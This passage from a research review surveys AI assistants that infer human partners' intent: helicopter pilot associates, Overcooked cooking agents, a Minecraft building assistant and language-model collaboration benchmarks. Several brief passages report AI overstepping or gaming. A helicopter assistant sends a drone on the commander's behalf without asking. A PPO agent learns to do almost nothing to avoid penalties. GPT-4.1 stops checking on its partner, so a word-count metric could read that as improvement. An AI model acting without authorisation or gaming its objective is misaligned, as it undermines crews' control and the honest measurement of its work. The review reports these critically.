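Ratings also leave out mistakes that pilots didn't notice, and the pilots knew when they had the associate, which may have affected their answers. Above all, a lower workload doesn't show that crews found more targets or survived more often. The team had recorded performance data but was still analysing it when Miller wrote. Even good results couldn't have shown how much the intent inference contributed, because no crew flew with the display changes but without it.

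The ratings do support Miller's more modest conclusion that pilots can accept an assistant that makes occasional mistakes. The paper suggests that the assistant's predictability and the four buttons may have helped.

### Forecasting when a crew will be overloaded

A later system for military helicopters adapts more to the crew's workload. Brand and Schulte describe it in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (2021). They designed it for missions in which the commander of a transport helicopter also directs several drones. The drones scout the route, but directing them adds to the commander's work and leaves the other pilot with more of the flying.

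The system infers what each pilot is doing from how they use the controls, where they look and what they say. It compares this with a detailed mission plan drawn from a task model. If a pilot hasn't started a planned task on time, the system treats the task as neglected.

It also forecasts workload. The task model gives every task a score for each of eight kinds of mental demand:

| | Spatial | Verbal |
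|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Reading a map | Reading text |
| Hearing | Locating a sound | Listening to the radio |
| Thinking | Picturing a route | Working through a message |

The other two are responding by hand and responding by voice. (The examples in the table are only illustrations.) The system adds up the demands of the tasks a pilot has to do at the same time and accounts for competition between tasks that need the same resource. Flying a difficult take-off while finding the helicopter on a map is hard because both tasks need spatial vision. A radio call would compete less. The system can run through the planned tasks in advance to predict when the total demand will pass a threshold.

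It steps in when it finds a neglected task, a workload peak or a sudden event such as an equipment failure. How much it does depends on the crew:

1. If the crew is already dealing with the problem and coping, it leaves them alone.
2. If they have missed the problem but could handle it, it directs their attention to it with a message and highlights on the screen.
3. If the extra work would overload them, it makes the job easier, perhaps by offering a solution they can accept with one button or by automating more of the task.
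4. If they can't handle the problem and the risk is high, it takes over the task and announces this aloud.

These steps depend on the crew's workload and the danger but, unlike the thresholds in the previous section, not on how likely the system is to be wrong about what the crew is doing. If it misreads a pilot's activity, it could take over a task that the pilot is about to do.

Brand and Schulte tested the system with trained military helicopter pilots in a simulator. In one case, a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off as enemy troops approached. The pilot hadn't finished the after-take-off checklist, which also switches on the aircraft's electronic defences. The system inferred from the pilot's gaze and actions that the pilot was busy flying the take-off and finding the helicopter on the map, so it completed the checklist itself. The pilot rated this help 6 out of 7 for feeling supported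 and 5 out of 7 for how clear the system's approach was.

In another case, the commander forgot to send a drone to scout the next part of the route. The system predicted that the commander was about to be overloaded, so it had the mission planner suggest the missing task. It then accepted the suggestion on the commander's behalf because the task was urgent. The commander found this very helpful, but the system had decided to send an aircraft without asking. A crew would need to agree beforehand that the system may do this.

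The researchers went through 45 interventions with the crews.

| Crews' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The kind of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The help was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| They clearly understood what kind of help it was | 78% |
| The timing was right | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
| It took away too much work | 11% |
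| It gave too little support | 14% |

Crews usually liked what the system did, but in about one case in five they didn't clearly understand which kind of help they were getting. When two people and a computer share the controls, that is risky because a pilot may redo a task the system has finished or skip one it has left to the crew. Brand and Schulte suggest that future versions announce in advance how they will divide the work.

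The system also corrected serious mistakes. Brand and Schulte say it saved the helicopter from total loss several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. They argue that an assistant that didn't know the crew's tasks couldn't have done this, but the trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that. For the landing gear, a simple alarm based on height, speed and gear position might have been enough. Knowledge of the mission probably mattered more when the system changed the flight path to avoid a threat.

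Brand and Schulte don't report the number of pilots or how often the system correctly identified what the pilots were doing. The ratings also cover only the times the system stepped in, so they leave out any times it should have stepped in but didn't.

### When the mission changes

Comparing a crew's actions with a plan works only while the plan is still good. If the pilots have dropped a task because the situation has changed, a system that treats the task as neglected will keep reminding them about it or even do it for them. Brand and Schulte's system reduces this problem by generating its plan during the mission, but it still has to identify what the crew is now trying to achieve.

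Künzel and Schulte (2023), in *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, propose to infer a pilot's goals and plans without relying on a plan set in advance. They would use Ramírez and Geffner's method, plan recognition as planning, with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to allow for uncertainty about how the mission will develop.

This could help a crew that has to improvise, but it was only a concept in 2023, with experiments still to come. Speed may be a problem, because Ramírez and Geffner's method could already be slow, and planning under uncertainty usually takes more computation.

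A more recent system, described in *Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model* (2025), relies even more heavily on procedures. It compares the buttons a pilot presses with standard sequences for different tasks, and scores how well the actions match, whether they are in the right order and how much of the sequence they cover. Using standard sequences avoids a problem that GRAIL would face, because aviation has few labelled recordings for a program to learn from.

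The test used 46 simulated cockpit buttons, five kinds of flight task and ten people with experience of flight simulation. The paper reports high accuracy. The test included broken-up sequences, abnormal actions and unusual orders, which makes it a useful check on whether the program can cope with untidy behaviour. But participants carried out tasks of known kinds and every button press was clear, so the test doesn't show whether the program could recognise that a pilot was doing something else entirely.

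### How much the procedures helped

Procedures seem to account for much of the success. OFMspert did well with commands that belonged to a known task and badly when people were browsing. Its developers also had trouble with the 727 but did better with the 757 and 767, where pilots' choices of autopilot modes gave them discrete actions to track. They had improved their method in the meantime, so the type of work may not fully explain the better results.

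Procedures also help a computer detect missing steps, which it could not do without an expected sequence. Callantine and colleagues describe an early aid by Hammer, Rouse and Rouse that dimmed each on-screen checklist step once the crew had done it. Compared with a paper checklist, the aid virtually eliminated procedural errors.

But the crews had other advantages. They trained with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for about 25 hours, they worked in a cockpit that recorded their actions, and they could correct the associate's mistakes with a button. None of the trials varied these separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

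Procedures are much less useful for inferring intent when the crew has to choose between them. A template for evasive flying didn't always distinguish an ambush from a planned attack. Similarly, a computer could store all three of the Swedish experts' responses to a lost drone link as procedures and still be unable to predict which one a particular pilot would follow.

A pilot may also break a procedure for a good reason. A system that checks the pilot's actions against the procedure will treat this as an error, and the better it is at catching real errors, the more often it may interrupt a pilot who is improvising. The four-button display lets the pilot correct the system, but only if they have time to use it.

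For the rescue robot, this approach would probably work best after the rescuer has found the man. If her crew has practised what to do next, the robot can track her steps and notice if she forgets one. The approach would help much less at the smoky junction, where going to the man and going to the electrical cabinet could both be correct procedure.

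## Do agents that model their partner work better with people?

The helicopter trials couldn't show how much the inference contributed. This is easier to measure in games, where a researcher can swap one agent for another, keep everything else the same and compare the teams' scores.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs to infer each partner's goal or strategy. Some build agents that do this and act on the result. Others expect an agent to adapt without a separate inference step if it trains with enough different partners. Suppose a rescuer always searches along the left-hand wall. A robot that infers strategies might identify this habit and keep out of her way, while a robot trained with many different rescuers might keep out of her way without ever identifying it.

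In an early experiment in 2007, Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal had untrained people work with a simulated robot that either acted on what it expected them to do next or waited and reacted. The anticipating robot improved the teams' best performances, and people thought it contributed more to the team's *fluency*, or how smoothly the partners' actions fit together.

### A kitchen for two cooks

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built what has become the usual test, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or use whatever is in front of them, but the cooks can't talk to each other. Each of the five kitchens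 makes cooperation hard in a different way.

| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks keep bumping into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to agree which way round to walk |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round |

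The game is quick to learn, computers can play it very fast, and teammates share a single score. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, would produce good partners for people. It had already produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. But an opponent's mistake can only help a competitive agent, while a partner's mistake can ruin a plan that relied on them. In one small example, a competitive agent takes a branch that guarantees 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the agent takes a branch worth 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes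 a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst result in the game.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play or with a population of other agents. They trained another agent with an imitation human, a program that had learned from recorded games to copy what people did in each situation. They had only about 16 recordings per kitchen. They used half to make this imitation and the other half to make a second one, which served as a test partner.

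The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test imitation. The agent that had trained with an imitation human did far better with that test partner. A trial with 60 real people, who each played all five kitchens with one of three agents, gave a similar but weaker result. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the rest. In some kitchens, its teams outscored pairs of people. The researchers compared the agents' scores but not the players' opinions of them.

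In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. The other agent held its course when carrying a plate to the pot but tended to follow the person's lead when carrying onions. People also adapted in Cramped Room, where they learned which path the self-play agent kept to and left it clear. The imitation humans couldn't learn during a game, which may explain why the gap was larger with them than with people.

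The winning agent doesn't infer anything about the particular person it is playing with. Its training gave it better expectations of people in general, so its success doesn't settle the disagreement. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitation helped because it was more erratic than a self-play partner and so exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents hadn't helped much, but they suggested testing it by training one agent across many kitchens.

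### What it is worth to know the partner's intent

The most explicit approach gives the agent a probability for each goal and trains it to act on those probabilities. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, using a maze with nine jobs, each at a marked square. Either partner can complete a job by reaching its square, which earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 2.

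The agent sees where the person is and, after every move, updates the probability that the person intends to do each job, as in the corridor. A neural network takes in all nine probabilities, both partners' positions and the list of finished jobs, and chooses the agent's next move. It trains in simulation with many sets of probabilities, so it learns what to do both when the person's intent is clear and when it isn't.

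Lin and colleagues compared it with three simpler methods. The table shows each method's average scores when it was given the person's true intent, inferred that intent, or treated every job as equally likely throughout.

| Method | Knows the intent | Infers it | Has no idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the probabilities | 776.1 | 775.2 | 773.4 |
| Choose the action most likely to be right | 769.0 | 768.5 | 763.4 |
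| Treat the likeliest job as certain | 768.7 | 763.1 | 754.5 |
| Weigh the jobs by their probabilities | 769.2 | 764.5 | 754.8 |

Lin and colleagues point out that the network did almost as well when it inferred the person's intent as when it was given it. It also did almost as well with no information about the intent. Inference raised its score by 1.8 points, less than the penalty for a single step, and the table gives no margins of error. Even without that information, the network beat all three simpler methods when they were given the true intent. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how it learned to plan. It still had the person's location, and may have learned to leave nearby jobs to them.

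The simpler methods gained 5 to 10 points from inference, so knowing more about a partner may help an agent most when it plans less well.

No people took part. The "human" was a formula that took the best step towards its current job with a probability of 0.925, so its goal was very easy to infer. If two jobs lie in opposite directions, one step towards a job multiplies the odds in its favour by about 35, compared with 2.72 in the corridor with β = 0.5. The simulated person also ignored the agent, except to cross off jobs the agent had finished.

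### Working out what kind of partner this is

A real cook may have no single goal for an agent to infer but still have a recognisable way of working. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent called TALENTS that sorts partners by strategy. The agent plays a harder version of the kitchen game, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders.

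1. A collection of programs plays several hundred games together.
2. A neural network learns to compress a stretch of one player's behaviour into eight numbers, from which it can predict what that player does next.
3. A standard clustering method groups similar behaviour into strategies. In one kitchen, it found 11.
4. TALENTS practises with new simulated partners generated from each strategy, and learns how to respond to each.
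5. During a real game, every strategy predicts the partner's next action. TALENTS gives more weight to those that predicted well and plays its response to the leading one.

The last step resembles Jain and Argall's filter but is more cautious:

weight before sharing ∝ old weight × P(action | strategy)^0.2

new weight = 0.6 × weight before sharing + 0.4 / number of strategies

The exponent of 0.2 shrinks the effect of each action. The second line, called *fixed share*, takes 40% of the total weight and divides it equally among the strategies, so that each keeps enough weight to recover if the partner changes.

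Suppose two strategies have equal weights, and the partner takes an action that has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second. Bayes's rule would raise the first strategy's weight to 0.67, but TALENTS raises it to only 0.52. Even if the partner keeps making such choices, the weight never passes about 0.55. TALENTS can still act, because it follows the leading strategy however small the lead. But a robot couldn't use these weights as the probabilities in a rule for when to ask.

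The paper compares TALENTS with two agents that don't infer a strategy during play. One, GAMMA, also trained with generated partners, and the other trained with the original programs. The table gives average scores with 12 new simulated partners when all three methods started from the most varied collection of programs.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained with original programs |
|---|---|---|---|
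| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS lost in the Forced Coordination kitchen. According to the paper, many of the generated partners were unhelpful, and an agent can't finish a dish alone in that kitchen, so TALENTS had little success to learn from. Preparing an agent for unhelpful partners can therefore leave it with too little practice at cooperating.

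The researchers tested whether the number of strategies mattered. The score was 651 with one strategy, which leaves nothing to infer, 866 with 11, and 649 with 16. So sorting partners helped only when the categories were well chosen. The number of strategies also changed which partners TALENTS practised with, so inference may not account for the whole gain.

In another test, the partner was replaced halfway through the game. A version of the agent without fixed share did not detect the change and scored lower in the second half.

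*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* then reports a trial with 119 people. Each person played three four-minute games in a single kitchen, one with each agent. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two agents, although it had never trained on human games. People also rated it significantly higher for fluency and trust than the agent trained with the original programs. The researchers excluded inactive players and survey answers from people who failed attention checks. The reported statistics imply that the score comparison included about 86 players and the ratings about 64.

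The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed in this trial. The game allows ten actions a second, and people manage three or four. A faster agent could raise the score just by doing more of the cooking, so the slowdown makes the trial a better test of cooperation. But the results don't show how well people would cope with an agent running at full speed, and the researchers suspect that the slowdown may have impaired the agents' longer-term planning.

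### Working out what the partner is building

The Minecraft game in *AssistanceZero* has far too many possible goals to sort into types. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, on a grid 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. For each position, the assistant estimates the probability of each type of block, including empty space. It also predicts the person's next actions, and uses both predictions to search through possible moves before choosing one.

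The researchers compared this with *PPO*, a common training method in which one network learns everything, including any useful predictions, from the score alone. They tested both in 1,000 games with an imitation human, in houses that neither had seen in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the imitation human placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO | 0% | 203 |
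| PPO with extra rewards and hints | 7% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 |

PPO learned to do almost nothing because most of its blocks were wrong early in training, and building less was the easiest way to avoid penalties. AssistanceZero learned to predict the goal separately, which gave it a clearer training signal from each game because its predictions could be compared with the finished plan. It did just as well when the researchers turned off its search during the test, so the gain didn't come from extra computation at that stage.

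In one study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. One assistant was AssistanceZero. Another had learned by imitating simulated builders and then an expert human assistant. The third was Micah Carroll, a human expert who had also led the Overcooked study.

With AssistanceZero, people placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-based assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

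The human study did not include PPO, so the evidence that separate goal prediction helps comes from the tests with the imitation human. The human study shows that the complete assistant was useful, but it counted actions on blocks, so it doesn't show whether people finished sooner.

### Many partners in many kitchens

Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens when training their agent, CECP (Cross-Environment Co-Play). They first had several programs learn by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, and saved early, middle and late versions of each to serve as weak and strong partners. CECP then practised with these partners, also in generated kitchens.

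While it practises, CECP has to predict what the game will look like one step later:

training objective = expected team score − λ × prediction error

Here λ sets how much the predictions count. The next state depends partly on the partner's move, so the agent can't predict it well without learning something about the partner. CECP has no list of goals or strategies, but it is trained to predict the next state. Zhang and colleagues report that when Jha and colleagues earlier tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, standard networks performed poorly.

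The first test of CECP was a simple game in which two partners had to meet at one of two places. Agents trained with the places fixed failed when the places moved. An agent trained by self-play on many arrangements coped with new places, but scored only about half as much as CECP when the partner was also new.

In the kitchen game, CECP had never trained in the five standard kitchens, while most of the agents it was compared with had trained separately in each. It still scored highest on average, both with other agents and with models trained to imitate humans. Each of those models had learned from only three to five recorded games.

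In the human trial, 73 people each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with CECP and five other agents in random order. Teams with CECP scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent. People also rated CECP as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the others.

The range of kitchens and the training in prediction probably contributed more to CECP's success than the variety of its partners. The agent with the most varied partners was not the best. On a measure of how differently the partners acted in the same situation, CECP's partners scored 0.30 on average, while those of its three population-trained rivals scored 0.31, 0.34 and 0.43.

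Zhang and colleagues then tested whether CECP anticipates its partner's moves. They compared the partner's current position with its position in CECP's predicted next state to get the predicted move (up, down, left, right or stay). These predictions were correct far more often than chance with CECP's best AI partners, and more often than chance with people. Beating chance is easy here, because someone crossing a kitchen usually keeps going the same way.

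CECP's internal activity also reflected how good its partner was. A simple classifier could use that activity to identify whether an AI partner was an early, middle or late version, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. When the partners were people, its estimates loosely matched the experience they reported.

CECP acts differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, CECP drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the rest to the partner. With a weak one, it walks to the upper pot to make sure at least one soup gets cooked.

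Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CECP's internal activity reflects a partner's general skill more than their specific intentions. Removing the prediction exercise lowered CECP's scores with other agents, but they didn't test that version with people. The human trial therefore can't separate the value of prediction from the value of varied practice.

### Better predictions and better teams

CECP predicted people's movements more accurately in games with higher scores. Its predictions may not have raised the scores, since skilled players score more anyway and may move more predictably.

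Carroll and colleagues also found that relying on a prediction can backfire. They built an agent that planned its moves around what the imitation human would do next. It worked well when tested with that same imitation, but got stuck in loops when tested with the other one, which was made from different recordings of the same game. The learning agent trained with a similar imitation handled the mismatch much better.

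The Minecraft researchers also tested which model of a person produces the best assistant. They tried models that plan, models that imitate recorded players, and models that combine the two. The table shows one of each. The middle column shows the typical probability that each model gave to the next action of a real person working with an assistant, calculated from the published error scores.

| Model of the person | Probability given to the person's actual next action | Share of a house built alone in 10 minutes |
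|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.1% | 100% |
| Imitation | 14% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 11% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built houses far too slowly. The combined model was slightly worse at predicting the next action, but its work progressed much more like people's. The combined models also produced the best assistants overall in tests with all the other models. An assistant that learns with an unrealistically slow partner may get little practice at helping with the later stages of a house. For a robot that has to bring the stretcher at the right moment, knowing roughly how long the rescuer will take may be more useful than guessing her next step.

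It is unclear whether inferring a partner's strategy is better than varied practice, because nobody has tested TALENTS and CECP with the same people in the same kitchens. Both groups of researchers tested PACE, an agent that gets extra reward in training for identifying its partner. It did worse than CECP with people. In simulation it scored 313, slightly less than an agent with no inference, while TALENTS scored 606. The TALENTS researchers think PACE needs several games to identify a partner, and they gave it only one.

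## Can language models follow a partner's intent and keep common ground?

A language model already has broad knowledge of everyday tasks from its training text, whereas most of the kitchen agents had to learn from practice games or recordings that onions go in the pot. Given a description of a rescuer picking up a pry bar and walking back to a jammed door, the model can suggest that she wants to force the door or wedge it open, without being given a list of goals. BALI uses a language model in this way to propose what a cook might be making.

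A language model that suggests sensible goals may still not keep a stable estimate of which one its partner has. It generates each answer anew from the text it is given, so rewording the same evidence can change how it ranks the goals. It also keeps no separate record of what both partners have accepted. For example, the conversation may include the words "second door", but the model has to work out each time whether the rescuer agreed on which door that was.

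### Describing a mind and tracking a partner

Suppose someone tells a language model that a man is lying behind a bed, and that a rescuer looked into the room, saw only smoke and walked on. If asked where the rescuer thinks the man is, the model may well answer "in another room". But the person telling the story has already picked out the facts that matter. A robot working beside the rescuer would have to notice for itself that she had looked in, work out what she could see, and tell her about the man before she got far down the corridor.

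*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) uses Riemer and colleagues' distinction between *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what a partner will do, and *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting to it. A language model can predict well and still continue with a plan that its own prediction shows to be pointless.

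### A puzzle that needs common ground

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, February 2026) tested a language model with live partners. A Helper sees a pattern of four pieces and tells a Worker how to build it. The Worker has 24 pieces, many of them alike, and can't see the pattern. The two communicate only by typing. After a practice round, each pair solves four puzzles that use the same four pieces in different arrangements, so a pair that agrees to call one piece "the spiral" can reuse that name.

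The researchers recruited 40 people online and paired each with GPT-4.1. Half the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's progress whenever the Worker sent a message.

Nobody can observe common ground directly, so the benchmark looks for several signs of it:

- whether the finished pattern exactly matches the target
- how many words and messages the pair needs
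- whether the partners come to use the same names for the pieces
- how often they ask for clarification, correct a misunderstanding or accept what the other has said

In earlier studies of similar tasks, pairs of people got quicker and used fewer words as they settled on names, and they talked more when they couldn't see each other's work. The pairs with GPT-4.1 only partly followed this pattern.

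Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, but they didn't become more accurate from one puzzle to the next in either case. When the Helper couldn't see the progress, pairs used about as many words, and they asked for clarification and corrected each other less often, even though they had more need to.

The transcripts suggest why. When a person working without the shared picture asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see their progress and went on to the next piece instead of asking them to describe what they had built. In another exchange, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a cream piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking because their questions had so little effect.

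The partners converged on some names, but mainly because people adapted to the model. GPT-4.1 used code numbers to move the pieces, and some people began using them too, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". The model kept repeating long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

These results also show that a falling word count is hard to interpret, since a benchmark that counted only words could score reduced effort as improvement. Human Helpers who could see the Worker's progress used fewer words over time, which suggests growing understanding. When GPT-4.1 was the Helper, its word count fell only when it couldn't see the Worker's progress, apparently because it made less effort to check.

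The study had ten people in each combination of role and view, so it could have missed a modest learning effect. It also had no human pairs using the same chat window, so some of the differences from earlier studies may come from typing. Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1. They used the newer GPT-5.2 only to label messages, so the results don't show whether newer models make the same mistakes as partners. Training may help. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which models adapted to do more of this checking collaborated better with people.

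### Predicting what people say they were thinking

One way to teach a model about partners is to show it what people were thinking as they worked together. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset collected for this purpose from 25 pairs of people doing a map task. The Guide has a map with a route on it, and the Follower draws the route on a similar map from typed instructions. One landmark is in a different place on the two maps, so the partners start with a gap in their common ground.

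The system interrupted people briefly at three points to ask what they were thinking. Afterwards, they went back through their own actions, 2,987 in all, and labelled each one with:

- the *team goal*, such as "clear on what to do" or "working toward a shared understanding"
- the *partner's intent*, which mostly meant whether they thought the partner had understood them
- their *own reasoning*, such as carrying out an agreed plan or repairing a mistake

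In about half the sessions, the Guide could watch the Follower draw. People in those sessions more often felt aligned with their partner, but their drawings were no more accurate (0.65 on average, compared with 0.67 when the Guide couldn't watch). This may be chance with so few pairs, but it suggests that partners can feel they share an understanding without doing the job any better.

Chen and colleagues then asked language models to predict the labels in six sessions set aside for testing. The table gives their accuracy in the three sessions where the Guide could watch, with the Guide's labels first and the Follower's second. The last row is a rough comparison based on how common each label was in those sessions, with both roles combined.

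| Model | Team goal | Partner's intent | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41% / 72% | 37% / 75% | 29% / 60% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 48% / 75% | 51% / 76% | 27% / 56% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 48% / 69% | 58% / 73% | 31% / 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% / 71% | 38% / 76% | 23% / 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on ALMANAC | 37% / 81% | 40% / 84% | 28% / 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on ALMANAC | 47% / 55% | 38% / 78% | 29% / 54% |
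| Always the commonest label | about 57% | about 71% | about 47% |

A score of 75% is much less impressive than it looks, because most moves have the same label. A program that always answered "understood and aligned" would have been right about the partner's intent roughly 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than that for Followers and much worse for Guides, though the comparison is approximate because Guides and Followers may have used the labels in different proportions.

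The models also had help from the labels the person had given to earlier moves, which they saw before each prediction. A robot working with a rescuer wouldn't have such a record of the rescuer's thoughts, and would have little need to infer them if it did.

The small Qwen model did best on Followers after training on 19 sessions, so training on such examples can help. Its accuracy on Guides didn't improve in the same way. Chen and colleagues suggest that a Guide's thinking is harder to infer because much of it is unspoken planning and monitoring, while a Follower's depends more on the instructions in the chat.

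Giving GPT-5.5 the labels also did little to improve its predictions of what people did. In the sessions where the Guide could watch, it predicted with 56% accuracy whether a Follower would next write, draw, erase, undo or start again. With the Follower's own label for that move, its accuracy rose only to 58%.

These results don't show whether GPT-5.5, which is much newer than GPT-4.1, would be a better puzzle partner. It was predicting the behaviour of recorded people, so it never had to ask a question, notice a misunderstanding or respond to the effects of its own advice.

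### Keeping a separate estimate of the partner

A designer can have the language model propose plans and use a steadier method to track the partner. Goel and colleagues did this with BayesBeliefAgent, which plays a harder version of the Overcooked kitchen game where the cooks make burritos. A language model chooses the agent's next task, such as chopping meat or washing a plate, and a simpler control program carries it out. A separate tracker estimates which task the partner is doing, using the same update as in the corridor example but with tasks in place of destinations. It bases the likelihoods on how the agent's own control program would move if it were doing each task. When the partner finishes a task, the tracker starts again with a prior based on how often the partner has done each task so far.

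The tracker also decides when to interrupt the agent. Before each update, it calculates how probable the partner's recent moves are under its current best guess. If that probability is below 0.04, the agent stops what it is doing and asks the language model for a new plan. This happens only if the guess had a probability of at least 0.65 and had been stable for three updates, and if the tracker hasn't interrupted the agent in the last six steps.

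Suppose the tracker assigns a 70% probability to the partner washing plates and 30% to the partner chopping. The partner then steps towards the chopping board, a move with a probability of 0.03 for someone washing and 0.6 for someone chopping. The low probability under washing triggers an interruption, and the update raises the probability of chopping to 90%. If the agent was on its way to chop, the language model can now give it another task.

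The threshold can trigger an interruption when nothing surprising has happened, because the test multiplies the probabilities of up to ten recent moves. Ten moves that each had a 70% chance would give 0.03 and trigger one. This may matter more with people, whose movements are less regular than a program's.

Goel and colleagues tested the agent with 12 simulated partners that preferred different jobs. The table averages the published scores over the three groups of partners in two of the kitchens. ProAgent is an earlier language-model agent that finishes its current task before planning again. TALENTS, the strategy-sorting agent from the previous section, has no language model.

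| Agent | Model | Open | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | GPT-4o | 556 | 248 |
| BayesBeliefAgent with no tracker | GPT-4o | 790 | 345 |
| Tracker only informs the model | GPT-4o | 854 | 423 |
| Tracker only interrupts | GPT-4o | 1,012 | 437 |
| Tracker informs and interrupts | GPT-4o | 1,097 | 467 |
| Tracker informs and interrupts | GPT-5.2 | 1,080 | 487 |
| TALENTS | – | 904 | 1,064 |

Telling GPT-4o what the partner was probably doing helped less than interrupting it at the right moment. Knowing the partner's task was also not enough for ProAgent. In the Open kitchen, ProAgent and BayesBeliefAgent identified the partner's task correctly almost equally often (79% and 78% of the time). But even when ProAgent was right, it chose or continued an unhelpful task 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. ProAgent's problem was therefore functional theory of mind, the ability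 to act on its predictions about a partner.

The tracker doesn't account for the whole improvement over ProAgent. Without it, the new agent still scored 234 points more than ProAgent in the Open kitchen, over two-fifths of the total gain. Other differences, such as the instructions given to GPT-4o, probably explain that part. Scores also varied widely between runs, and with one group of partners in the Open kitchen, ProAgent did slightly better than the full GPT-4o version.

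Switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 barely changed BayesBeliefAgent's scores, and ProAgent's fell slightly. Both agents scored close to zero in a third kitchen, Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a dish alone. In the Ring kitchen, TALENTS scored more than twice as high as BayesBeliefAgent. Goel and colleagues conclude that the language model's planning is now the main bottleneck.

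The clearest benefit was in how often the agent interrupted itself. In the Open kitchen, it did so about twice per game with the partners who preferred plating and washing.

| What triggers a new plan (GPT-4o) | Interruptions per game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves contradict the estimate | 2 | 1,533 |
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| Partner finishes a task or picks up something relevant | 169 | 1,510 |
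| A second language model recommends it | 119 | 1,480 |

The scores are similar, so choosing carefully when to interrupt saved work without losing points. But the interruption counts seem to leave out the planning calls that the agent makes whenever a task ends normally. A game lasts 2,400 steps and a task times out after 30, so the language model must plan at least 80 times per game, even with only two interruptions. The agent has to wait for each of these calls.

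### Turning the model's reasoning into quick rules

If the language model does its thinking before the game, the agent needn't wait for it at all. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, use GPT-4o to write a set of if-then rules for the original kitchen game. The system, Co-π-tree, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes one decision tree that predicts the partner's current task and another that uses the prediction to choose the agent's task.
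2. GPT-4o turns both trees into ordinary computer code.
3. The code plays with a practice partner and keeps a log of its predictions, actions and failures.
4. GPT-4o reads the log, picks out a rule that did harm and suggests a repair.

The system repeats this ten times and keeps a new version only if it scores at least as well as the best so far. In one kitchen, the first version fetched a dish as soon as any soup was ready, even if another onion could have gone into a pot. GPT-4o found that rule and changed it to put the onions first. This change and two other repairs raised the average score from 160 to 187. Because the rules are readable, a person could have found the same fault and fixed it by hand.

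Co-π-tree makes about 30 or 40 calls to GPT-4o over ten rounds of four steps, all before the real game begins. It makes no further calls for later games in the same kitchen. Compared with the average for ProAgent and CausalPlan, which consult a language model during play, Co-π-tree made 77.7% fewer calls in a complete run and took 97.1% less time per decision. If those agents took two seconds per decision, Co-π-tree would take about 0.06 seconds.

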